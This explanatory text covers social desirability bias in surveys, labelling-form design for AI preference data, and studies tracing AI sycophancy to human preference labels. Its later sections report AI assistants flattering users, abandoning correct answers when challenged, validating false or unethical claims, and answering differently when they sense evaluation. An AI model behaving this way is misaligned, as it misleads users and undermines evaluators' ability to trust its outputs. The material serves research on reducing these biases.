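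Defenders of the style view can reply that a bias can be real even if it is measured badly. The best evidence comes from testing the same people in different situations, because their character stays roughly constant while their reasons to exaggerate change. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees generally had higher desirability scores when they were applying for their program than three years later, although they largely kept their rank order. Lanz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Müller and Moshagen in which people played the dictator game for both imaginary and real money. The difference between their imaginary and real giving was related to their impression-management scores, which suggests exaggeration. Yet high scorers also cheated less on another task, which suggests real honesty. The score seems to reflect both exaggeration and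 honesty, which is why subtracting it doesn't work.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Forced choice addresses the bias through the questionnaire's design. People choose which of two statements describes them better, and the researcher pairs statements that are equally desirable, so wanting to look good doesn't help anyone choose. For example, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) pairs "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", which both score 9 out of 9 for desirability, and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties", which both score 1.03.

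Scoring the choices takes some care. If a researcher just counts how often a person picks statements about each trait, everyone's counts add up to the same total, and a person who is high on every trait looks like a person who is low on every trait. Thurstonian models try to avoid this by working backwards from the choices to the traits. Each statement $j$ has a utility for person $i$,

$$\mu_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_i,$$

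where $\theta_i$ is the person's level of the trait that the statement reflects, and $a_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects it (negative for a reversed statement). The comparison between a left and a right statement depends on

$$\eta = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

In the simplest version, with no tendency to favor either side, the chance of choosing the right-hand statement is $\sigma(\eta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Okada and colleagues use a seven-point scale, from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate, so their model also estimates the cut-off points between answers.

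Suppose someone has an agreeableness of 1.0 and a neuroticism of −0.5. "Respect others" has a strength of 1, so its utility is 1.0. "Remain calm under pressure" is a reversed neuroticism statement with a strength of −1, so its utility is −1 × −0.5 = 0.5. Then $\eta$ is −0.35, and the person picks the calm statement 41% of the time. If the wish to look good adds 2 to both utilities, their difference doesn't change, so the figure stays at 41%. If it adds 0.6 to the calm statement alone, the figure rises to 52%, so it matters that the paired statements are matched on how good they make a person look.

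A developer could apply the same idea to approval labels by pairing AI responses that are equally respectable, so that this content-linked bias cancels. The preference model would then learn which of two tasteless jokes is funnier, or which of two earnest answers is clearer. But it would have no direct evidence on whether a good tasteless joke is better than a dull earnest answer, because the developer would have removed those comparisons.

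### Desirable answers from language models

Okada and colleagues tried forced choice on nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people with known personalities and had each model answer as each person, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared the same statements in 30 matched pairs.

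The statements in each pair were matched on desirability, as rated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' ratings of a separate set of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The two statements in a pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues divided the average shift between honest and flattering answers by the standard deviation of the shifts. With separate ratings, every model's answers shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits. All 45 shifts were statistically significant, compared with only 4 of 45 with matched pairs. The pairs recovered the imaginary people's personalities less well, though most correlations with the true profiles were still at least 0.5. Part of this loss may come from the design, since the models gave 60 ratings but made only 30 comparisons.

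However, the format hides a person's overall goodness, whether real or fake. If low neuroticism counts as the good end of that trait, each of the 30 pairs contains two statements from the good ends of their traits or two from the bad ends. If one person is better than another by the same amount on all five traits, and all the statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the two people will give the same answers. An instruction to look good produces much the same uniform shift, which the format also hides. Differences in strength between statements give the scoring model some information about a person's overall level, but perhaps not much. The correlations with the true profiles don't rule this problem out. With five unrelated traits, scores that measured only a person's relative strengths would still correlate at about 0.89 with the true traits.

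The experiment also measured how much models flatter themselves when asked to, which may differ from how much they do so unprompted. Okada and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues, who found that models give more desirable answers when they can tell that someone is evaluating them.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models play 5,441 imaginary American voters and compared their answers to ten political questions with those of real survey respondents. The models gave too many socially approved answers, such as support for more government help with health insurance, even though they weren't asked to make a good impression. Asking in neutral, third-person language what "this respondent" would think reliably brought two of the three models closer to the real answers. Reversing the questions gave mixed results, and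 telling the models to be sincere didn't reliably help. Most of the improvements depended on the question.

On every question with a clear approved answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so political bias could explain some of the gap. Chapala and colleagues suspect it comes largely from training models not to express harmful stereotypes. A developer who uses such models in place of human raters could pass the preference for approved answers on to the next system.

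### Hiding the individual answer

If people exaggerate to impress others, anonymity should help, but the evidence is mixed. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* combines studies comparing computer and paper questionnaires and finds almost no difference in how much people answered to look good (an effect of 0.01). Lanz and colleagues cite another analysis in which people were more willing to report sensitive behavior on a computer. The results may differ because admitting to a specific act is riskier than describing one's personality. Comparing computers with paper is also a weak test of anonymity, because paper forms can be anonymous too. Promises of confidentiality can even backfire by making people suspicious.

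*Randomised response* protects people even if they don't trust the researcher. Suppose a labelling company asks 1,000 raters, "Have you ever marked a response down mainly because approving of it would look bad?" Each rater secretly tosses a coin. On heads they say yes whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means. If $p$ is the chance of heads, $\pi$ is the true share of raters who have done it, and $\lambda$ is the share who say yes, then

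$$\lambda = p + (1-p)\,\pi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{\lambda - p}{1-p}.$$

If 620 of the 1,000 raters say yes, the estimate is (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 24%. About 500 of the yeses came from the coin, and the other 120 came from the 500 or so raters who answered truthfully. A rater who says yes has a 39% chance of having done it, so the answer reveals little about that rater.

With this protection, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, against 1.4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly, so the company would need about five times as many raters for the same precision. The method also relies on people following an odd instruction. If one in ten of the raters who toss heads are unwilling to say yes, the total drops to 570 and the estimate falls from 24% to 14%. Lanz and colleagues report that randomised response reduces desirable answering on average but can confuse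 people and make them suspicious. For some sensitive behaviors it has done worse than a direct question.

Randomised response can't correct any one person's answer, so it's useless for judging a job applicant. This limit matters less for a preference model, which learns from patterns across many labels. If raters used the same coin method to give thumbs-up labels, the chance of a thumbs-up for each kind of response would be one half plus half the true approval rate, and a developer could train the model to allow for this.

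A *list experiment* conceals each rater's opinion of any one item by asking only how many items they like. Suppose 500 raters read three harmless AI responses and report how many they liked, while another 500 read the same three plus a tasteless joke. If the first group likes 1.90 responses on average and the second likes 2.25, about 35% of raters liked the joke, assuming that adding it doesn't change how people count the other responses. If a third group of 500 rates the joke openly and only 20% approve, the gap of 15 points is an estimate of social desirability bias for that response. The estimate is rough, because with a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points.

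### From self-descriptions to approval labels

This research provides indirect evidence that paid raters give answers that make them look good. Edwards, Crowne and Marlowe, and Lanz and colleagues studied what people say about themselves, while Okada and colleagues and Chapala and colleagues studied language models. None of them studied paid raters judging AI responses.

The comparison between people answering personality questionnaires and raters is plausible but loose. Liking a cruel joke reveals less about a person than admitting to cruelty, so raters may have less reason to hide their opinions. But a company that pays and checks its raters usually knows who gave each label, which gives raters a reason to try to look good. The bias is most likely where a label reveals the rater's values, as with jokes about ethnic groups or arguments for an unpopular policy, and least likely for a question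 about spreadsheet formulas.

A gap between a rater's private and stated approval counts as bias only if the developer wanted the rater's own opinion. If the developer told raters to mark down offensive jokes, a rater who privately laughs at one and then marks it down is following the instructions correctly. Asking raters what most people would think of a response might make them less guarded, as indirect questions can in surveys, but the label would then record a guess about other people's opinions.

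## Labelling experiments on question form and AI suggestions

The form of a question changes what people say about themselves in surveys. Researchers have tested whether it also changes labels by giving the same items to different groups of paid raters on different screens. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 American raters to judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

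### Five screens for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned each rater to one of five screen designs, and three raters labelled each tweet under each design. A tutorial defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate its members. It defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive to some people but does not meet the definition of hate speech.

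| Design | How raters answered | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for the whole batch of tweets, then offensive language for the same batch | 54.4% | 33.5% |
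| E | Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech for the same batch | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters using the single screen gave the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the two categories together made raters think more about the difference. Acquiescence could also contribute, because a separate question about each category gives raters more chances to say yes. The higher figures are therefore not necessarily more accurate, and there is no answer key for hate speech to check them against.

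Raters also answered yes less often to a question when it came second, in three of the four comparisons. The biggest drop was for offensive language, from 59.0% to 54.4%, when raters had already been through the whole batch once. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe found a larger effect. Raters in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

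Fatigue may explain some of this. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports a follow-up in which raters became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. Survey respondents tend to say yes more when they are tired, whereas these raters said no more. But a "no" here lets the tweet pass, so if a company used these labels to decide what to allow, tired raters would still be approving more.

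### What the models learned

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each design. They used BERT, an older language model that developers often adapt for classifying text, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They scored the models on test labels pooled from all five designs, averaging the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen models in the middle.

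These differences are small, and the scores only measure agreement with other raters' labels. The models' predictions are more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, predictions of offensive language from the four split designs agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with those from the single-screen models at only 0.68 to 0.75. Training on thousands of labels should average out much of the random disagreement between raters, so the remaining gap probably comes from the screen design, and a developer who used only one design could not detect it.

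### Checking an AI's suggestions

Raters often start from a label suggested by an AI system, because checking a label is faster than creating one from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Bias in the Loop*, using 2,784 raters and ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, raters saw a figure "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and included realistic mistakes, such as a figure from the wrong year.

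Half the raters only had to mark a suggestion as wrong if they rejected it, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Beck and colleagues scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

The raters who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that controlled for raters' characteristics, the drop in rejections remained, but there was no difference in accuracy.

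Accuracy can therefore hide a shift towards approval. Suppose the typing requirement makes raters miss 3 more of every 100 wrong suggestions and wrongly reject 9 fewer of every 100 right ones. (These figures are invented, but they fit the result.) With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{3 \times 9 - 4 \times 3}{7} \approx +2 \text{ points.}$$

If the AI were right nine times in ten, the same shift would raise accuracy by almost 8 points, even though raters would catch fewer of its mistakes. A developer who wants to know whether raters approve too easily should count missed errors separately.

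### Why extra work produces approval

Imagine a rater who thinks a suggestion is wrong with probability $p$. Getting the label right is worth $v$ to the rater, and rejecting the suggestion costs extra effort $k$. Rejecting is worthwhile only if

$$pv - k > (1-p)v, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2v}.$$

When rejecting takes no extra effort, the rater rejects anything that is more likely wrong than right. If the rater values avoiding the extra effort a fifth as much as getting a label right, the threshold rises to 60%, and a rater who is 55% sure of a mistake approves it. Obvious mistakes are still worth rejecting, so the extra approvals are mainly in doubtful cases. The experiment had many of these. Raters caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the labelling rules to spot.

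Survey researchers know well that respondents who notice that one answer brings follow-up questions start giving the other, even when it's false. This bias differs from acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes", because it favors whichever answer takes less work. Reversing the wording wouldn't remove it, because a rater who says yes to "Is this figure wrong?" would still have to type the correction.

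Avoiding effort may not fully explain these results. A rater who has to type the right figure must first find it, and may discover that the AI was right. That would explain fewer mistaken rejections, but not more missed errors. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak. They suggest having one group of raters judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves effort by approving.

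### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a low opinion of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The raters who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those favorable to AI, so an ordinary pool of online workers may lean towards approval.

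The test favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a more reliable AI, rejecting correct suggestions would hurt their performance more. Beck and colleagues also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something other than their scepticism may have made the sceptics careful.

Showing raters three wrong suggestions at the start, rather than three right ones, made them no better at catching later errors. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of raters didn't improve accuracy either. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much approval the suggestions caused.

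Raters who like AI probably score all AI responses higher by a similar amount, so this bias should matter less when they choose between two AI responses than when they give a single response a thumbs-up.

### Training raters to fit the model

Researchers usually look for a formula that fits people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people choose so that their answers would fit the formula. Their raters compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game, where each move subtracts a point, each coin adds a point and reaching the goal adds 50.

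Suppose two paths each take three moves. The first passes over two coins but leads away from the goal, for a total of −1 points. The second has no coins but leads straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. A formula based on points so far predicts that people will prefer the first path, while one based on regret, meaning how far each move falls short of the best available one, predicts that they will prefer the second.

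Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move raters towards one formula or the other in three ways:

- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 raters per group saw each path's points or regret on the screen. Their choices moved clearly towards the formula behind the numbers.
- **Training.** Ten raters per group learned to calculate points or regret and to choose accordingly. This also worked for both formulas. When raters trained on one game and then judged another, it worked only for points.
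- **Rewording.** Nine raters per group saw a different question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Rewording the question could also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third formula, based on expected results, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

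Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aren't changing what people value, only how people express it. They could check this in the game because they had taught every rater the point values. They learned a set of values from the raters' choices and tested whether a vehicle following those values would drive well. The interventions helped in most cases. But when raters had trained to count points, the learned values produced comparatively poor driving, even though the raters' choices fitted the points formula much better. The researchers attribute this to the formula, which can leave the true values unidentified.

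So a better fit between the preference model and the labels doesn't show that the labels are less biased. With chatbot responses there are no known point values to check against, and the risk of teaching raters to confirm an assumption is much greater. For example, a developer could train raters to always choose the more detailed response. Their choices would be consistent and the preference model would predict them very well, but the labels would be biased towards length. To claim that training had removed a bias, the developer would need an outside standard, such as whether raters more often chose the factually correct answer.

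The interventions are better understood as ways of asking a more specific question. Researchers who ask raters "Which response is more accurate?" instead of "Which response do you prefer?" at least tell them not to reward flattery. The driving game can't show whether that wording reduces sycophancy. Most chatbot training also judges responses one at a time, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between their formulas largely disappears in that setting.

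### Design rules for labelling forms

These experiments and the survey research behind them support a few rules, but the evidence from AI preference labels is uneven.

| Rule | Evidence from AI preference labels | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Make approving and rejecting equally easy | None yet | Checks of AI suggestions; surveys |
| Randomise which response comes first | Direct tests with human and AI raters | Surveys |
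| Randomise the order of items | None yet | Tweet labels; surveys |
| Offer a "no preference" option | Some, mostly about training methods | Surveys, with mixed results |
| Put separate questions on separate screens | None yet | Tweet labels |

A thumbs-up should take as much effort as a thumbs-down, so either both should open a form asking for a reason or neither should. Asking every time takes more time and may tire raters, so it may be better to ask about a random sample of both.

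**Random order.** Human raters seem to favor one position only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of choices between AI responses, raters favored the second response by 5.1%, and part of that may be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI raters, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Order can affect AI raters much more. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four of them without a tie option, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs.

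Randomising the order of the responses keeps a rater's lean towards one position from helping one system, although the rater still leans. For example, a response with a lead of 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry model should win 62% of the time. If a rater adds 0.2 to whichever response is shown second, the better response wins 67% of the time when shown second and 57% when shown first, which averages out at 62%.

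The order of the items can also affect the labels, because a rater may judge a response more harshly after reading an excellent one or get careless towards the end. Eckman and colleagues therefore advise giving each rater the items in a different random order.

**No preference.** Suppose 30 raters in 100 prefer response A, 10 prefer B, and 60 have no preference. If the form forces a choice and the 60 split evenly, the result is 60 to 40. The same result could come from 100 raters who all have a weak preference, and the preference model can't distinguish the two cases. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that leaving out ties distorts the strength of preference that a model learns, though it derives this from assumptions about how raters choose. In *TODO* (2024), language models trained on labels that included ties consistently did better than models trained by direct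 preference optimization, which treats every pair as a win and a loss.

Human raters do use the tie option. When both responses in *PARIKSHA* contained made-up content, they picked a winner only 53% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI rater. Without a tie option, raters would have had to favour a response with made-up content in every one of those pairs.

The argument against offering "no preference" is that some raters will choose it to avoid thinking. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, which draws on nine survey experiments, fits that suspicion: it found that "no opinion" appealed most to the least educated respondents. A tie option might also lose some real preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Separate buttons for "equally good", "equally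 bad" and "can't tell" would at least show what raters meant.

Kern and colleagues show that combining questions on one screen changes the answers, but not that separate screens give better ones. They found no clearly best design and recommend using several. For preference labels, that could mean asking some raters about accuracy and tone on one screen and others on two, then checking whether both groups prefer the same responses.

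## Three preference datasets and the pull towards agreeing with the user

Even a well-designed labelling form doesn't remove bias linked to a response's content, such as raters' tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Researchers have found this tendency in large public datasets of raters' choices, but they disagree about how much of AI systems' sycophancy it explains.

### Anthropic's helpfulness data

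The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. They then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of raters' choices that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants.

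GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. For each feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Sharma and colleagues then fitted

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that adds up features. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much a feature helps a response get chosen when the other features are equal. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

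No feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. They paired a response that convincingly agreed with the user against one that corrected the user, and five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. For the most plausible misconceptions, it scored the agreeing response higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. The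 agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgements are probably part of the cause of sycophancy. They did not claim that these judgements were the whole cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and training against its preference model increased only some forms of sycophancy.

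### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A response that "matches the user's beliefs" may be right to do so. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a good response agrees. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for truthfulness, but a single weight for agreement can't show whether raters reward agreement only when the user is right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. Agreement is warranted when the user's claim, preference or view of themselves deserves it, and unwarranted when the situation calls for correction or qualification. The opposite mistake is unwarranted pushback, in which the system challenges a user who is right.

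They used a language model as a grader. It first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or unverifiable (such as "My boss yelled at me today"). It then places the response on a seven-step scale of agreeability:

| Score | Response to the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
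| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omits a relevant concern |
| 5 | Implicitly validates the claim |
| 6 | Explicitly validates the claim |

Fixed rules determine from the two labels whether any agreement was unwarranted. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism and the response calls the science "complex and still debated". This counts as unwarranted agreement because it treats a false claim as an open question, even though the response never says the user is right.

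Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, and the grader matched their majority label on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a response that the majority had cleared. The grader therefore overstates how common unwarranted agreement is, but this matters less when comparing preferred and rejected responses, since it grades both.

### The margins

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three datasets, keeping only exchanges in which the user made a claim. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as the user and picked the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two responses, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people in five countries chose the best of four responses. The researchers split each of those choices into three pairs, matching the winner with each loser.

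| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equal | Margin | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | +10.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | +8.6% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | +1.5% | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. It depends partly on how often the two responses tie on agreeableness. Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the Bradley–Terry model, 59% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36.

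Much of this pull seems to come from raters' dislike of unwarranted pushback. In Chatbot Arena, a response that pushed back without warrant won 26% of the time against one that didn't, while a response that agreed without warrant won 55% of the time against one that didn't. The corresponding figures are 41% and 58% in HH-RLHF, and 39% and 50% in Community Alignment. A developer would want raters to mark down unwarranted pushback, so only part of the overall margin is a bias.

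The margins don't control for other features, so some agreeable responses may have won because they were longer or clearer. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features, but not for whether the user was right. Combining the two methods would give a better estimate than either alone.

The result doesn't depend on the choice of grader. Two other language models often graded individual pairs differently from the original grader, but both produced a positive margin in every dataset. Random grading errors tend to shrink a margin, so the true pull may be somewhat stronger than the margins in the table.

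### False claims about right and wrong

The datasets differ most when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or other people. In a case of this general kind from the researchers' test bank, a user plans to ruin his landlord's ratings with reviews from several accounts because the landlord ignored black mold. A good response sympathizes about the mold but objects to the fake reviews.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
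|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, a bigger margin than on valid factual claims. We would expect this pattern if voters liked flattery. Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable response.

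The size of this contrast is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a figure for any group with more than 100 pairs, and a group barely over that threshold would have a standard error of about 7 points. At that size, the Chatbot Arena margin would still be clearly above zero, but the −2.3% could easily be chance.

Chatbot Arena voters also don't always want agreement. When users made invalid claims but signalled that they welcomed criticism, the margin for agreement was −3.5%. Users who seemed defensive or had made up their minds wanted agreement much more, even for valid claims, where the margin was 21.8% compared with 13.4% among open users.

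### Raters, instructions or examples

The three datasets have different raters, different instructions and different examples, so a comparison between them can't isolate the cause.

The mix of examples clearly matters for the overall margins. Chatbot Arena has fewer valid claims, more invalid claims and more defensive users than HH-RLHF. Claims about the users themselves appear in 37% of Community Alignment's exchanges, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. The mix of topics can't by itself explain the gap on invalid moral claims, because that comparison already holds the type of claim fixed, though the claims may still differ within that type. The responses also differ between datasets. Community Alignment has so many ties that its raters seldom had a clear choice between agreement and correction.

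Language doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7%. Nationality might matter. American raters in that dataset favored more agreeable responses by 10.1 points when the user made an invalid factual claim, but less agreeable ones by 14.2 points when the user made a contested claim about their own character. These figures come from only about 125 and 89 choices respectively, and there were too few invalid moral claims from Americans to report a result.

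Instructions could also have an effect. A Chatbot Arena voter may just pick the response they like, while a participant in a study of values may think harder about what a response ought to say. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this plausible but didn't test it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the pull is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. A rater who believes the user's mistake will think the agreeing response is correct, and the user is the person most likely to believe it. This fits Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions. But it can't fully explain the pull, because Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes preferred responses that agreed with misconceptions attributed to other people.

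A cleaner test would copy Kern and colleagues' experiment on tweets, which randomly assigned raters to different screens. A developer could show the same pairs of responses to the users who wrote the prompts and to strangers, and tell half of each group to reward accuracy. Any difference between the groups would come from the raters or the instruction, because the examples would be identical.

### When training increases agreement

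A bias in the labels doesn't automatically make the trained system more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out the conditions under which it does.

They treat training as a change in how often the system gives each possible response. Training multiplies the probability of response $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the preference model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. This exactly solves the usual RLHF problem of raising the score without drifting too far from the starting system, but real training only approximates this solution.

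Suppose the user has said something false. Let $A$ be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. The change in the agreement rate is then

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\text{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]},$$

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting system's responses. The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. Training increases agreement in exactly those cases.

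Suppose the starting system agrees with a certain false claim 40% of the time, corrects it with an explanation 30% of the time, and corrects it curtly 30% of the time. The preference model scores the correction with an explanation highest and the curt correction lowest.

| Response | Score | Before training | After weak training ($\beta = 1$) | After strong training ($\beta = 20$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
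| Agrees | 0.5 | 40% | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| Corrects and explains | 0.6 | 30% | 36.3% | 84.7% |
| Corrects curtly | 0 | 30% | 19.9% | 0.0% |

With weak training, the multiplier is $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ for agreement. For corrections it averages 1.41, because the curt ones lower the average. Agreement therefore rises even though the highest-scoring response is a correction. Strong training reduces agreement, because that correction displaces the other responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction can flip, so a developer can't assume that more training makes a bias worse.

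The change also depends on how much the starting system varies between agreeing with the user and correcting them. If it corrects the user every time, training has no agreeing responses to reinforce, so even a biased preference model won't make it agree more often.

### Finding the bias in the choices

Under weak training, the direction of the change depends only on average scores. In the example, agreeing responses average 0.5 and corrections average 0.3, so agreement rises. Shapira and colleagues show how to trace that gap back to the raters. Take every pair with one agreeing and one correcting response, let $P$ be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing one, and average the log-odds:

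$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

In the example, agreement beats the explained correction 47.5% of the time (log-odds of −0.1) and the curt correction 62.2% of the time (+0.5). The average of these log-odds, $B$, is +0.2, the same as the gap between the average scores. $B$ always equals that gap if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the preference model learns them perfectly. If the choices don't follow it, $B$ can have the wrong sign, unless it is large compared with the preference model's errors.

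Agreeing responses can win most comparisons even when $B$ is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 62% of the time, but the tenth endorses something so dangerous that it wins only 0.7% of the time. Agreement then wins 56% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is slightly negative (−0.05), because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. The margins from the Meta study are based on counts of wins, so they can't settle which way training would push. Calculating $B$ directly is harder because it requires the probability that the agreeing response wins in each pair, which a single choice doesn't reveal.

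### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested three public preference models on trivia and other factual questions. The user suggested an answer in some prompts and challenged the system's answer in others. For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the preference models gave the supportive responses a higher average score.

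They then sampled several responses from a different system and kept the one that scored highest. With more samples, agreement rose on the prompts where the preference model had favored it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The system was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30% to 40% figure may be partly an artefact. The instruction to support the user could have produced a warmer style that preference models score higher whether or not the response agrees with the user, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Agreement also isn't a failure in some of their cases, such as the prompt version in which the user suggests the correct answer and the example that asks for the system's favorite color.

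### How much human labels explain

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have repeated the human-label explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training. They measured three open models before and after preference training. The models had already learned to predict text and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate example answers.

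| Model | Abandons a correct answer when challenged | Agrees with the user's opinion | Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

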